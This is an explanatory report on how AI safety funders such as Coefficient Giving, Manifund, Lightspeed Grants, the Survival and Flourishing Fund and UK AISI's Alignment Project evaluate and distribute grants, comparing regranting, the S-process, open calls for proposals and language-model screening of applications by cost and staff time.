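High evaluation costs can push newcomers to ask for more than they need. One commenter on a small-grant fund encouraged applicants who wanted money only for web hosting to also request money for their next few steps, such as legal and accounting help, so that nobody has to handle a new application every few months. Another commenter still wanted people to feel free to ask for $1,000 to $5,000, because some projects should begin with a cheap pilot and get more money only if the pilot works.

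A small grant can also be worth much more than its first-year results suggest, as MATS showed. Suppose a $25,000 grant has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a group that can later use $5 million at 1.5 times the value of the funder's alternative. The later grant would add $2.5 million in value over that alternative, so a one-in-ten chance of making it is worth $250,000. If the first investigation takes 15 hours at $5,900 an hour, the total cost is about $114,000, including the grant itself. Even after adding a share of the later investigation's cost, the small grant is worth making, even if the other nine in ten such grants achieve nothing.

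The odds in this example are invented, though, and if a funder gives $25,000 to almost anyone, far fewer than one in ten of its grants will succeed.

Newcomers with strong reputations have less trouble. Resolution is new, but its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, a research group that had received an early grant through Manifund. The people most likely to lose out are those unknown to grantmakers who need only a little money to show what they can do.

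### Relying on one funder

Large grants can leave an organization dependent on whoever made them. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results to show. Epoch's list of the donations it has received states amounts totaling roughly $50 million, of which about $47.8 million came from Coefficient. The list leaves out donations below $70,000, and Epoch also earns money from contracts with companies and governments.

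Other donors would have to give Epoch about $22.7 million a year to bring Coefficient's share of Epoch's new donations down to half. That is more than Schmidt Sciences expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. If Coefficient changed its priorities, few other funders could replace its support.

The time evaluation takes also discourages funders from supporting the same grantee. If three funders each spend 40 hours investigating a group, they use 120 hours when one 40-hour investigation would have been enough. Sharing one investigation would save most of that time, but a mistake in it could mislead all three.

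A large budget can come from several funders. FAR AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organization's main supporters.

### Large grants to groups that make small ones

A large funder can support small projects by giving one big grant to an organization that selects them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fund had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 awards. Because the fund chose the recipients, OpenAI had to make only one funding decision.

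US law makes it easier for private foundations to give through an intermediary. Under *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, a federal regulation reproduced by Missouri Southern State University, a foundation's grant doesn't count as a grant to the final recipients if the intermediary controls the selection and makes it completely independently of the foundation. The foundation loses this advantage if it chooses the recipients itself.

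If Coefficient funds an intermediary to make small grants, someone still has to evaluate them. Suppose Coefficient gives the intermediary $5 million for 100 grants of $50,000, and each takes ten hours to evaluate. If Coefficient's own grantmakers did this work, their 1,000 hours would be worth $5.9 million at $5,900 an hour, more than the grants themselves. If the intermediary can find good evaluators whose time is worth $150 an hour, the same work costs $150,000, or 3 percent of the grant money. Most of that saving disappears if the intermediary hires people who would otherwise have worked at Coefficient.

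Resolution will try this on a small scale. Its $108 million base includes a modest regranting budget, which it plans to spend on strong alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure it relies on. Some of its founders come from the team that ran the Alignment Project, so they should know the field well enough to judge small proposals quickly. But reviewing other people's proposals takes time from their own research, and anyone they fund will still depend indirectly on Coefficient.

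## Whether regranting and part-time evaluators can replace full-time staff

A large funder that pays someone else to make small grants still needs good evaluators, and full-time ones are hard to hire. Regranting and the S-process both rely mainly on people who have other jobs. In regranting, each person gets a budget and decides alone how to spend it. In the S-process, several people rate the same applicants and an algorithm turns their ratings into grants.

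### How a regrant works

A host organization raises the money and chooses the regrantors, usually researchers or others who know part of the field well. Manifund's regrantors have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. A regrantor hears about a project from a colleague or reads a proposal on the public site, then offers an amount and usually explains why. Other regrantors and outside donors can see the offer and add to it. Manifund checks that it can legally fund the project, then pays.

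A regrantor who already knows the applicant can decide quickly. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a leading expert on AI consciousness. The grant paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. According to Manifund, Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model.

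### How the S-process divides money

Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do at each project, for different levels of funding. This gives the order in which the evaluator would fund them. The funders read the evaluators' reasoning and decide how much money each evaluator should direct. In the version that Lightspeed Grants used in 2023, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It spends each evaluator's budget in that evaluator's preferred order, as if nobody else were giving.
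2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project, it refunds part of their money. If four evaluators each gave a project the same $1,000, each gets $750 back.
3. It spends the refunds on whatever each evaluator would fund next.
4. It repeats this until there is little or nothing left to refund.

Suppose Ana and Ben are evaluating a research lab, a policy group and a training course. The values below are invented.

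| Next $100,000 | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, first $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Lab, second $100,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Policy group, first $100,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Course, first $100,000 | 4 | 9 |
| Course, second $100,000 | 2 | 6 |

If each has $200,000, Ana gives all of hers to the lab, while Ben gives $100,000 to the course and $100,000 to the lab. Both have now paid for the lab's first $100,000, so each gets $50,000 back. Ana's refund goes to the policy group and Ben's goes to the course.

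The funders can change the result by trusting one evaluator more than the other.

| Ana's budget | Ben's budget | Lab | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The lab gets its full $200,000 every time because both evaluators rate it highly. The budgets affect only the projects they disagree about.

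Without the refunds, the lab would have received $300,000, more than it could use well. Donors who expect overfunding often wait for someone else to give first. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightspeed Grants, calls this "donor-chicken". With refunds, a donor who gives early doesn't have to pay the full amount.

Ben could still take advantage of Ana. If he pretended to see no value in the lab, she would pay for all of it and his whole $200,000 would go to the course. The total would rise from 26.5 to 28 by his values and fall from 25 to 23 by hers. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that evaluators can game the system somewhat, but thought they couldn't do it without being obvious.

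Harmful projects are a bigger problem. In the process Lightspeed described, an evaluator can give money to a project but can't reduce what another evaluator gives. If Ben thought the policy group would do serious damage, the group would still receive $50,000 from Ana's budget unless a funder heeded his warning. The same rule also lets an unusual project get money when only one evaluator sees its value.

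### Speculation grants

A full S-process round takes months, but a speculation grantor has a balance to spend and can fund an urgent project alone before the round ends. Lightspeed called these early grants "venture grants" and offered applicants who opted in an answer within 14 days. It used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors and their balances.

At the end of the round, Lightspeed raised or cut each grantor's budget according to how much value it thought their early grants had produced. Over several rounds, this would move money toward grantors whose choices others endorse. But the assessment comes within months of the grants, so it mostly compares one group's expectations with another's rather than with results.

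The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors and main evaluators sometimes disagree. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the main round recommended $34.33 million in 2025, and that speculation grantors had already paid out another $590,000 beyond the final recommendations. That extra sum is small relative to the total, and some of it may have gone to good projects that the main evaluators underrated.

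Speculation grants can also serve as a filter. The fund's rounds have generally required a project to receive one before the main evaluators consider it, although evaluators can also admit applications themselves. Habryka planned to drop this requirement in his new program, according to the discussion of his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. Dropping it should help applicants whom no speculation grantor knows, but it would give the evaluators more to read.

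### The first trials

The FTX Future Fund ran a regranting program in 2022, but the fund collapsed that November, before anyone could compare the regrants' long-term results with those of ordinary grants. The collapse is not evidence against regranting, because it had nothing to do with who chose the grants.

Lightspeed Grants held its only round in the summer of 2023. About 600 applicants requested roughly $150 million, or $350 million if every project got the most it could use. The initial budget was $5 million, but more money arrived during the round, and the organizers reversed some of their rejections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund put the final total at $9.62 million. Money clearly limited this round, since the organizers could approve more projects without searching for new ones.

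Five evaluators in the Lightspeed round received $20,000 each, and Habryka estimated that running the round took about eight months of his organization's staff time, much of it his own. If each evaluator worked 150 hours (an illustrative figure that allows 15 minutes per application), the round took a little over one person-year. It therefore distributed about $8 million in grants per person-year, compared with $23 million a year for each member of Coefficient's AI grant teams. Lightspeed's grants were probably smaller, but its part-time evaluators still needed full-time staff to support them.

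Lightspeed had donors for its grants, but Habryka didn't repeat the round, partly because he couldn't find money to run it. He thought he would need about $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy would pay only for his organization's work on the forum LessWrong, and that support soon ended too. FTX was also suing his organization, which made it harder to distribute millions of dollars.

### Manifund's record

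Manifund has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* lists $5.1 million in 331 grants from 22 regrantors, an average of about $15,000. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, regrantors gave $2 million in 146 grants. Many were tiny, including one of $600 for a student's poster at a conference in Tokyo.

Some early grants went to people who later became much better known. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, from Manifund's regrantors, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, received about $37,000 when it was run part-time on $35,000 a year. It now has five full-time staff.

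Manifund has also been open about grants that fit the program poorly. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* discusses three, totaling $550,000, nearly a fifth of what regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle.

| Recipient | Amount | Why it fit poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a pilot benchmark | $200,000 | The proposal was confidential, Epoch had other funders, and the benchmark might speed up AI progress |
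| AI Frontiers, a site for writing on AI safety | $250,000 | The regrantor was also leading the project |
| SaferAI, a French risk-management group | $100,000 | The group might have been growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders |

Richardson thought all three organizations did good work. There was also a good case for the SaferAI grant, because the group couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and had few other potential funders. His colleague Austin Chen noticed that the grants that fit poorly tended to be large ones to established organizations, each made by a single, extremely busy regrantor. A regrantor with little time will naturally choose a group she already trusts, but full-time grantmakers are also most likely to know that kind of group.

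That pattern persisted in the 2025 cycle. The eight largest recipients got about $1.1 million, more than half of the total. The research group Forethought alone got $365,000 from five regrantors. Most of these projects had support from several regrantors, which suggests that different people can reach the same view, but also that they know the same projects. If ten regrantors all know the same founders, they will cover much less of the field than ten who know different founders.

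### Did one grant pay for the whole program?

While raising money for its 2026 program, Manifund claimed that its regrantors' grants to one project were now worth more than everything they had ever given. In 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the organization to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund treated the grants as a stake in a startup and calculated that the stake had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, compared with the $5.2 million given across the whole program.

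A startup investor owns shares she can sell, but Manifund owns no part of Resolution. Coefficient's grant shows that Coefficient expects Resolution to do well, which is evidence that it will. But the grant is also a cost, and most of the research it will pay for has not happened yet.

If Resolution does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Coefficient's next-best use of the money, spending $7.6 million there is worth $3.8 million more, which doesn't cover the $5.2 million. To cover it, Resolution would have to do about 1.7 times as much good per dollar. The gain would be larger if Coefficient's money would otherwise have gone unspent.

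Money that Timaeus would have raised anyway also shouldn't be credited to the regrants. In 2025, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without them, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that they had mainly brought it into existence several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led the team, gave the regrants more credit. He said the public support had helped his group build credibility, and he was "pretty sure" it had played a significant role in securing later grants.

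If the regrants raised Timaeus's chance of getting this far by 10 percentage points, they account for $380,000 of the $3.8 million gain. That is still more than twice what the regrantors gave, without counting the research Timaeus did in the meantime. The regrants were probably excellent, but on these assumptions the gain from them falls far short of the program's cost.

Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out. One success among 331 grants gives a donor little evidence about the results of the next $5 million, though highlighting it is reasonable up to a point, because a funder that takes risks expects a few successes to make up for many failures. Manifund asked Claude, an AI model, to rank its past regrants in hindsight, then drew its published list of successes from the top eight. A better test would be to choose a measure of success now and, in a few years, use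 it to compare all 146 grants from the 2025 cycle with grants of similar size that full-time staff made.

### Useful knowledge and conflicts of interest

Evan Hubinger, who gave most of the money for Timaeus, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training program, so he knew things about Hoogland that no application form would reveal. Richardson considered this the ideal case for regranting, because a donor who trusts Hubinger can also rely on his private knowledge of other people. The same relationship might make it hard for Hubinger to turn Hoogland down.

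The AI Frontiers grant involved a more direct conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to his own center's project and became its editor-in-chief. Richardson argued that a donor who admired the center could have given to it directly, whereas regranting is meant to draw on Hendrycks's ability to find other good projects. Hendrycks objected, citing an earlier grant of his that he considered similar. It funded a set of test questions on dangerous knowledge that has since become a standard benchmark, and Manifund now lists it among its best grants. Regrantors with a conflict of interest can still choose good projects, so forbidding such grants would prevent some good ones.

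Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons for their grants, and some disclose conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization, and disclosed that her employer was working with it. Donors can give a recommendation less weight when they know about a conflict, but someone has to read the disclosure and be willing to object.

Conflicts of interest could become more common as AI company staff gain money to give. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and it wants them to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. They know the research well, but they may fund groups that test or criticize their employers. Two of the three regrantors who supported Apollo Research in 2023, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo later tested. Someone without ties to Anthropic should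 probably review such grants, though these ties don't mean the money influenced Apollo's tests.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new program, Lightcone Commons, charges for its work to try to avoid the problem that stopped Lightspeed. On top of their grants, funders pay 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators who directed the money, with lower fees for funders who distribute large amounts. On a first round of about $20 million, the platform's share would be $600,000 before discounts, slightly more than Habryka had wanted for a year of Lightspeed.

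The evaluators' share would be $400,000, or about $27,000 for each of fifteen people. At $150 an hour, that pays for nearly 180 hours, a little over a month of full-time work. An evaluator would need to direct $7.5 million a year to earn $150,000. Because evaluators earn the fee by winning funders' trust, it should encourage careful recommendations. But an evaluator earns nothing for persuading a funder to save its money for a better year.

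The platform also simplifies how funders share costs. Each funder and evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If a funder giving $3 million and another giving $1 million both want a $400,000 project, the first pays $300,000 and the second pays $100,000. Funders can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave if they dislike the result.

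Applicants answer four questions, and evaluators can recommend organizations that never applied. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that the host decides whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, provides fiscal sponsorship. Still, Habryka warns that sending money to some countries, particularly Russia and India, is nearly impossible.

Recommendations from the first round were due around October 23, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided. Nobody can know yet whether the grants were good. The second round, which should end in January 2027, will show whether donors return and whether the same evaluators are willing to do the work again.

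### The same people in several programs

Part-time evaluators are scarce too. Mowshowitz has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times and evaluated for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Scott Alexander spent part of 2026 evaluating for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected to hold his next ACX Grants round the following winter, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. A new program that hires either of them may take time away from an existing one.

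Sharing evaluators also spreads the same opinions across more funds. An applicant whom Mowshowitz rates poorly could be at a disadvantage in both S-process programs. Lightcone Commons reduces this risk by letting funders bring their own evaluators, which helps most if those evaluators don't already belong to the same circles.

Well-known generalists can't always fill gaps in expertise. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) reports that when Alexander ran his program that year, he had to pass over several AI alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them. He suggested that those applicants try OpenAI's fast grants. Specialists could have judged the proposals more easily, but they often have less time. Marius Hobbhahn meant to use his Manifund budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In December 2025, he gave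 about half of what he had left to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he acknowledged was outside that plan. He may have lacked good applicants, or time to look for them.

Even at Manifund, two people, Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen, made nearly half of the grants in the 2025 cycle, although most were small. Chen works at Manifund, so some of these grants came from its own staff.

Regranting can add to the supply of grantmakers by giving newcomers practice, but that practice can also lead them to other work. Becker started as a regrantor in 2023 and had joined METR's technical staff by 2025, though he still makes regrants.

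### Could these programs grow a hundredfold?

Manifund thinks regranting is much easier to expand than a foundation, because a new regrantor can start with a small budget and get more if the first grants look good. With $5 million, Manifund would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million for top-ups and costs. This plan is realistic because it needs only about three times as many regrantors as in 2025.

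A hundredfold increase in Manifund's regranting would mean $200 million a year, a fifth of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. If each regrantor's budget stayed at its 2025 size, Manifund would need 1,300 regrantors. By Marcus Abramovitch's rough count, only about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. If Manifund kept 13 regrantors, each would have about $15 million. At the 2025 average of $14,000 a grant, each would make about 1,100 grants a year. Even at ten hours a grant, each regrantor would have enough work for more than seven full-time jobs.

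Regrantors could make larger grants instead. If they made the same number as in 2025, the average grant would be about $1.4 million. But Chen and Richardson thought regranting added least for large grants to established organizations, and a careful regrantor would want to spend much longer on each grant of that size.

Manifund's best argument for regranting is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because people come across a few excellent opportunities in their ordinary work, without searching. Once a regrantor has funded those, she has to look for projects as a professional would, but with less time. The program should therefore grow mainly by adding people who know different parts of the field, rather than by giving the same people much larger budgets.

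The S-process can handle sudden increases in money more easily. In the example with Ana and Ben, another $100,000 would fill the remaining gaps at the policy group and the course without further evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has handled such increases in practice. Its 2025 round went far above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and so did its 2026 round. Twelve evaluators worked on the 2026 round, about one for every $5 million.

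This works only while the evaluators still have good projects on their lists. With ten times as much money, the fund would soon give organizations more than they could use well, or fund proposals its evaluators had barely read. It could recruit more evaluators, but then it would face much the same shortage as the foundations.

Part-time evaluators can most easily replace full-time staff in making small first grants to people they know and in dividing money among established applicants. They can also do some active grantmaking. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000, and Becker saw an opportunity that Long was hesitating to take. But those projects already had someone to lead them, and searching for a founder is much harder alongside another full-time job.

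## Whether open requests for proposals let a small team give more

In a request for proposals, a funder describes the work it wants, and applicants figure out who will do it, how, and for how much. This moves part of the grantmakers' work to applicants and is meant to let the existing team give more, whereas regranting adds people who can choose grants.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving had open requests for proposals in technical AI safety research and AI governance. It has since closed both, even though the technical request helped a very small team make many grants.

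### From a written scope to a decision

The funder's largest task, setting out what it wants to fund, comes before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research covered 21 areas, such as testing whether AI models can hide dangerous behavior. Coefficient starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund and marked three others as having a high bar. A researcher with two ideas could therefore drop the less promising one before a grantmaker had to read it.

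Writing this kind of guide is slow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with Jake Mendel in which the trainee might draft one section of a future call, which usually involves long literature reviews and consulting many outside people. Coefficient acknowledged that its 21 areas leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew, not necessarily the most important ones. This saves time later because reviewers don't have to learn a new field for each proposal, but it also means the call reflects the team's blind spots.

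Applicants then send an expression of interest, a short pitch that lets the funder reject poor fits early. The pitch for the technical call was 300 words, and Coefficient aimed to answer within two weeks. For the governance call, Coefficient suggested spending no more than an hour on the pitch and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. It judged the pitches mainly on the plan for reducing risk and the applicant's record and strategic judgement, and waited until the next stage to look more closely at budgets and possible harms.

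A two-stage application process also saves applicants time. If 600 people each spend an hour on a pitch and 120 of them then spend four hours on a full proposal, they spend 1,080 hours in total. If all 600 wrote full proposals, they would spend 2,400 hours.

Coefficient expected to need only a full proposal and a short video call to decide on a small grant for technical research. Larger grants required more discussion. Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months. It asked some applicants to revise and resubmit their pitches, so its grantmakers were still shaping projects as well as judging them.

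Universities help publicize open calls for free. At a March 2026 seminar, an Ohio State staff member described current calls from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient to faculty, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). The university also keeps a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities. This publicity brings in researchers whom AI safety grantmakers may never have met, though most of them already have academic jobs.

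### What 800 applications cost to review

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has published the clearest figures for a large AI safety call for proposals. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's team checked every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 projects, about 7 percent of all applications and 59 percent of the shortlist.

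UK AISI did not say how many hours this took. For illustration, suppose that writing a call takes 300 hours, a first look at each application takes half an hour, and each shortlisted proposal takes 15 hours.

| Call | Total staff hours | Staff hours per award |
|---|---|---|
| 800 applications, 101 shortlisted, 60 funded | 2,215 | 37 |
| The same, with 800 more weak applications rejected at first look | 2,615 | 44 |
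| The same as the first row, but outside experts do 10 of the 15 hours | 1,205 | 20 |
| 800 applications, all reviewed in full, 60 funded | 12,300 | 205 |
| 100 applications, 4 shortlisted, 2 funded | 410 | 205 |

Most of the saving comes from the short first look. Doubling the number of applications adds only seven hours per award if staff can quickly recognize the weak ones. If 100 of those weak applications reached the shortlist, the figure would rise to 69 hours. That could become a bigger problem as more applicants use AI models to write polished pitches.

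Shared criteria also save time because a reviewer reading several proposals on the same question has to learn the background only once and can see which plan is best. Reviewing in rounds, as UK AISI did, makes this comparison easier. Coefficient reviewed pitches as they arrived, which gave early applicants faster answers but meant judging each pitch against a general bar.

Outside experts save staff time only if they can judge a proposal without much help. They can often tell whether an experiment would work, but have more trouble judging whether policymakers would listen to a policy group. That may depend on private conversations or the group's reputation with one political party. Coefficient said it might consult outside advisers on governance proposals, but warned that answers could take longer when those advisers were busy.

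The last row of the table shows a call with few good applicants. It takes little staff time in total, but the time per award is as high as if the funder had reviewed all 800 applications in full. A direct search would take less staff time if a grantmaker could find and recruit a suitable founder in less than about 200 hours.

Several narrow calls can also take more work than one broad call. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. That is an average of fewer than three recipients per subject, so the work of writing each call and finding reviewers is spread over few awards. NSF halved its number of calls when it lost staff.

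Schmidt Sciences seems to make many grants with few staff. By the rough count in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it made more than 13 AI safety grants per full-time staff member in 2025, compared with about five per person on Coefficient's AI grant teams. Schmidt had two AI safety calls with proposals due in May 2026, according to TDAI. One offered up to roughly $5 million for research on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI, and the other $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behavior in language models. Such calls may explain part of the difference in grants per person, but the staff count may leave out Schmidt's reviewers.

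### Coefficient's two calls

Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million through the technical call over five months, and had much more available if it received enough good proposals. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and cover anything from computing costs to a new research organization. Coefficient described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand, and encouraged people to send a pitch even if they weren't sure they would accept the money.

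That measures demand well, but it also brings in proposals from people who may later say no. Coefficient doesn't seem to have published how many people applied, how many received grants or how much it spent through the call.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, credited the request for proposals with helping the technical team's giving grow from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the team spent the $40 million it had planned for the request, that would account for about 36 percent of the increase. The team may have spent more, and some of the grantees might have approached Coefficient anyway.

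The team had three grant investigators at the end of 2025 and made about 200 grants that year, or about 67 per investigator. If each investigator had 1,500 hours for grants, they spent about 22 hours of their own time per grant, including time spent on proposals they refused. Other staff and outside advisers may have helped, so the total time per grant could be higher. Even so, three people could hardly have made that many grants without a call that brought in proposals on subjects they knew.

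Some of the money still went to groups Coefficient knew well. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant made through the call to an existing grantee, Redwood Research, for collaborations with outside researchers. This is an efficient use of a call, because Redwood can find and supervise those researchers so that Coefficient doesn't have to.

The timing also helped. Berger wrote that by early 2025, more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier. In his view, the technical field's main shortage had shifted from useful research approaches to money and talent. An open request for proposals suits that situation because many researchers can propose variations on methods that reviewers already understand.

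Coefficient Giving intended to keep its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance open indefinitely, but warned from the start that it might have to pause the call if it lacked staff to evaluate submissions. The call covered six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies. Coefficient closed it on January 25, 2026, to shift staff toward finding and filling important gaps itself.

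Nothing in the closing notice suggests that the applications were poor. Coefficient was excited about those it had funded, expected its governance giving to keep growing and thought it would probably open more such calls, though it had not decided when. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, later wrote that he would rather have enough staff to both search for founders and read pitches. He presumably thought another hour would do more good if spent on searching than on reading.

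The governance call was also a poor way to get the kind of project his team now wanted. Coefficient generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims and preferred applicants with a strong record, often at an established institution. These preferences make proposals easier to judge but turn away many would-be founders. Coefficient also asked people who needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first, which saved its staff time but left the smallest projects to funds with fewer grantmakers.

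The technical team ran short of staff too. After its deadline of April 15, 2025, it kept the form open for three months, mainly for people it had asked to revise their pitches. It was slow to answer other late applicants because most of its staff had moved on to later stages of the project. The team wrote in a job notice that autumn (Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, 2025) that researchers had shown substantial interest throughout the year. It said that with more staff it might reopen the call, perhaps permanently. In the meantime, it had to "aggressively triage" the promising proposals it received.

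Open requests for proposals probably let a small technical team make many more grants, but they don't remove the need for grantmakers. A successful request can make a staff shortage more obvious, because more good proposals arrive than the team can investigate. A fixed deadline is easier to manage than an application form that is always open, since the team can set aside a few months for review and then return to other work. But a researcher who has a good idea after the deadline may have to wait for the next round.

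### When nobody suitable applies

An open request for proposals can't fill a gap if no qualified people apply. In December 2025, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. His examples included policy work in important but neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave.

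Muehlhauser also wanted a more robust system for tracking and reporting AI incidents. Coefficient's governance call, still open at the time, listed an AI incident tracking database as an example of a project it could fund. The call also invited work on protecting AI models from theft, another gap on his list. Announcing the funding had evidently not been enough to fill either gap.

The database was only one example on a long page, so this isn't a fair test of what a call for proposals can do. A separate call with a fixed budget for incident tracking might have attracted a good team. But someone qualified to lead such a project may already have a demanding job and never look at funding announcements. Coefficient Giving also thinks AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a new call may mostly move people from one useful project to another.

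A funder could respond by describing the project it wants in more detail, but Berger warned in March against the "strategic funder" trap, in which funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Grantees often understand their own field better than funders do. Both of Coefficient's AI safety calls left room for proposals outside the listed subjects, which reduces that risk but also gives reviewers more unfamiliar proposals to assess.

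### What refused applicants lose

More than 740 applicants to the Alignment Project's first round received nothing. If each spent five hours applying (another illustrative figure), together they spent about 3,700 hours, more than the staff time in the first row of the table. Some of that time may have been useful, for instance if it led to a better research plan. But applicants learn less when a funder doesn't explain its rejections, and Coefficient didn't plan to give feedback on most governance pitches.

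Applicants also bear the risk that the funder changes its mind. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals for a call on AI and forecasting on February 7, 2026, then announced 18 days later that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It kept reviewing the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced, according to its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting. Funders can limit how much work applicants waste by keeping the first stage short and committing a minimum budget before they open a call.

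A funder can also save staff time by stating clearly what it doesn't want. In June 2026, Coefficient was offering $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, particularly in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) told the university's researchers that the call was not for developing new AI tools for specific health outcomes. Many researchers would otherwise have proposed such tools, and Coefficient's staff would have had to read and refuse their pitches.

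## Whether language models can take over part of the review

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a long document and write comments on it for less than a dollar. A funder that could trust those comments might handle more applications without hiring anyone. The time saved would depend on which part of the review the model does.

In the earlier illustration based on the UK AI Security Institute's call, the first look at 800 applications took 400 of the 2,215 staff hours. A model that did this first look perfectly would cut staff time per award from 37 hours to 30, or from 44 to 30 if 800 more weak applications arrived. Staff would still have most of the work, because most of the remaining hours are spent on the shortlist.

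### Sorting applications

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses software to screen applications to its health research program. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The software uses three small language models trained on past proposals and their review scores. They are older models that classify text and can't write comments on it. Each model sorts a new proposal into a top, middle or bottom group. If all three put it in the bottom group, two experienced reviewers take a quick look, and either can send it on to full review.

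| Year | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by reviewers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which quotes a report in *Nature*. That year, the screening cut full reviews by about 11 percent. If we assume for illustration that a quick look takes 20 minutes and a full review takes eight hours of experts' time, the foundation used about 80 hours to save about 600. Most of the hours saved are outside reviewers'. An AI safety funder whose own staff reject weak pitches after a quick look would save much less time.

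In the 2022 trial, the foundation ran the software alongside normal review of every proposal, so it could see what it would have lost. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interview stage. But the quick reviewers rejected two proposals that went on to win funding. The software had flagged one of them. The other was among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in, and in real use it would have gone straight to full review. The program makes roughly 30 grants a year, so losing even one is noticeable.

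Both projects were very different from what the program usually funds. Software trained on past winners may flag an original proposal because it is unfamiliar, which is a serious drawback for a fund that hopes for a few unusual successes. The quick reviewers also worried that knowing about a flag would make them more likely to agree with it.

General-purpose language models can screen proposals without being trained on years of scored ones, but they can reject too many. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 959 proposals to an Indian government program, using the screening committee's decisions as the standard. Of the 323 proposals the committee had kept, the model kept only 148, while a simple method based on hand-picked keywords kept 255.

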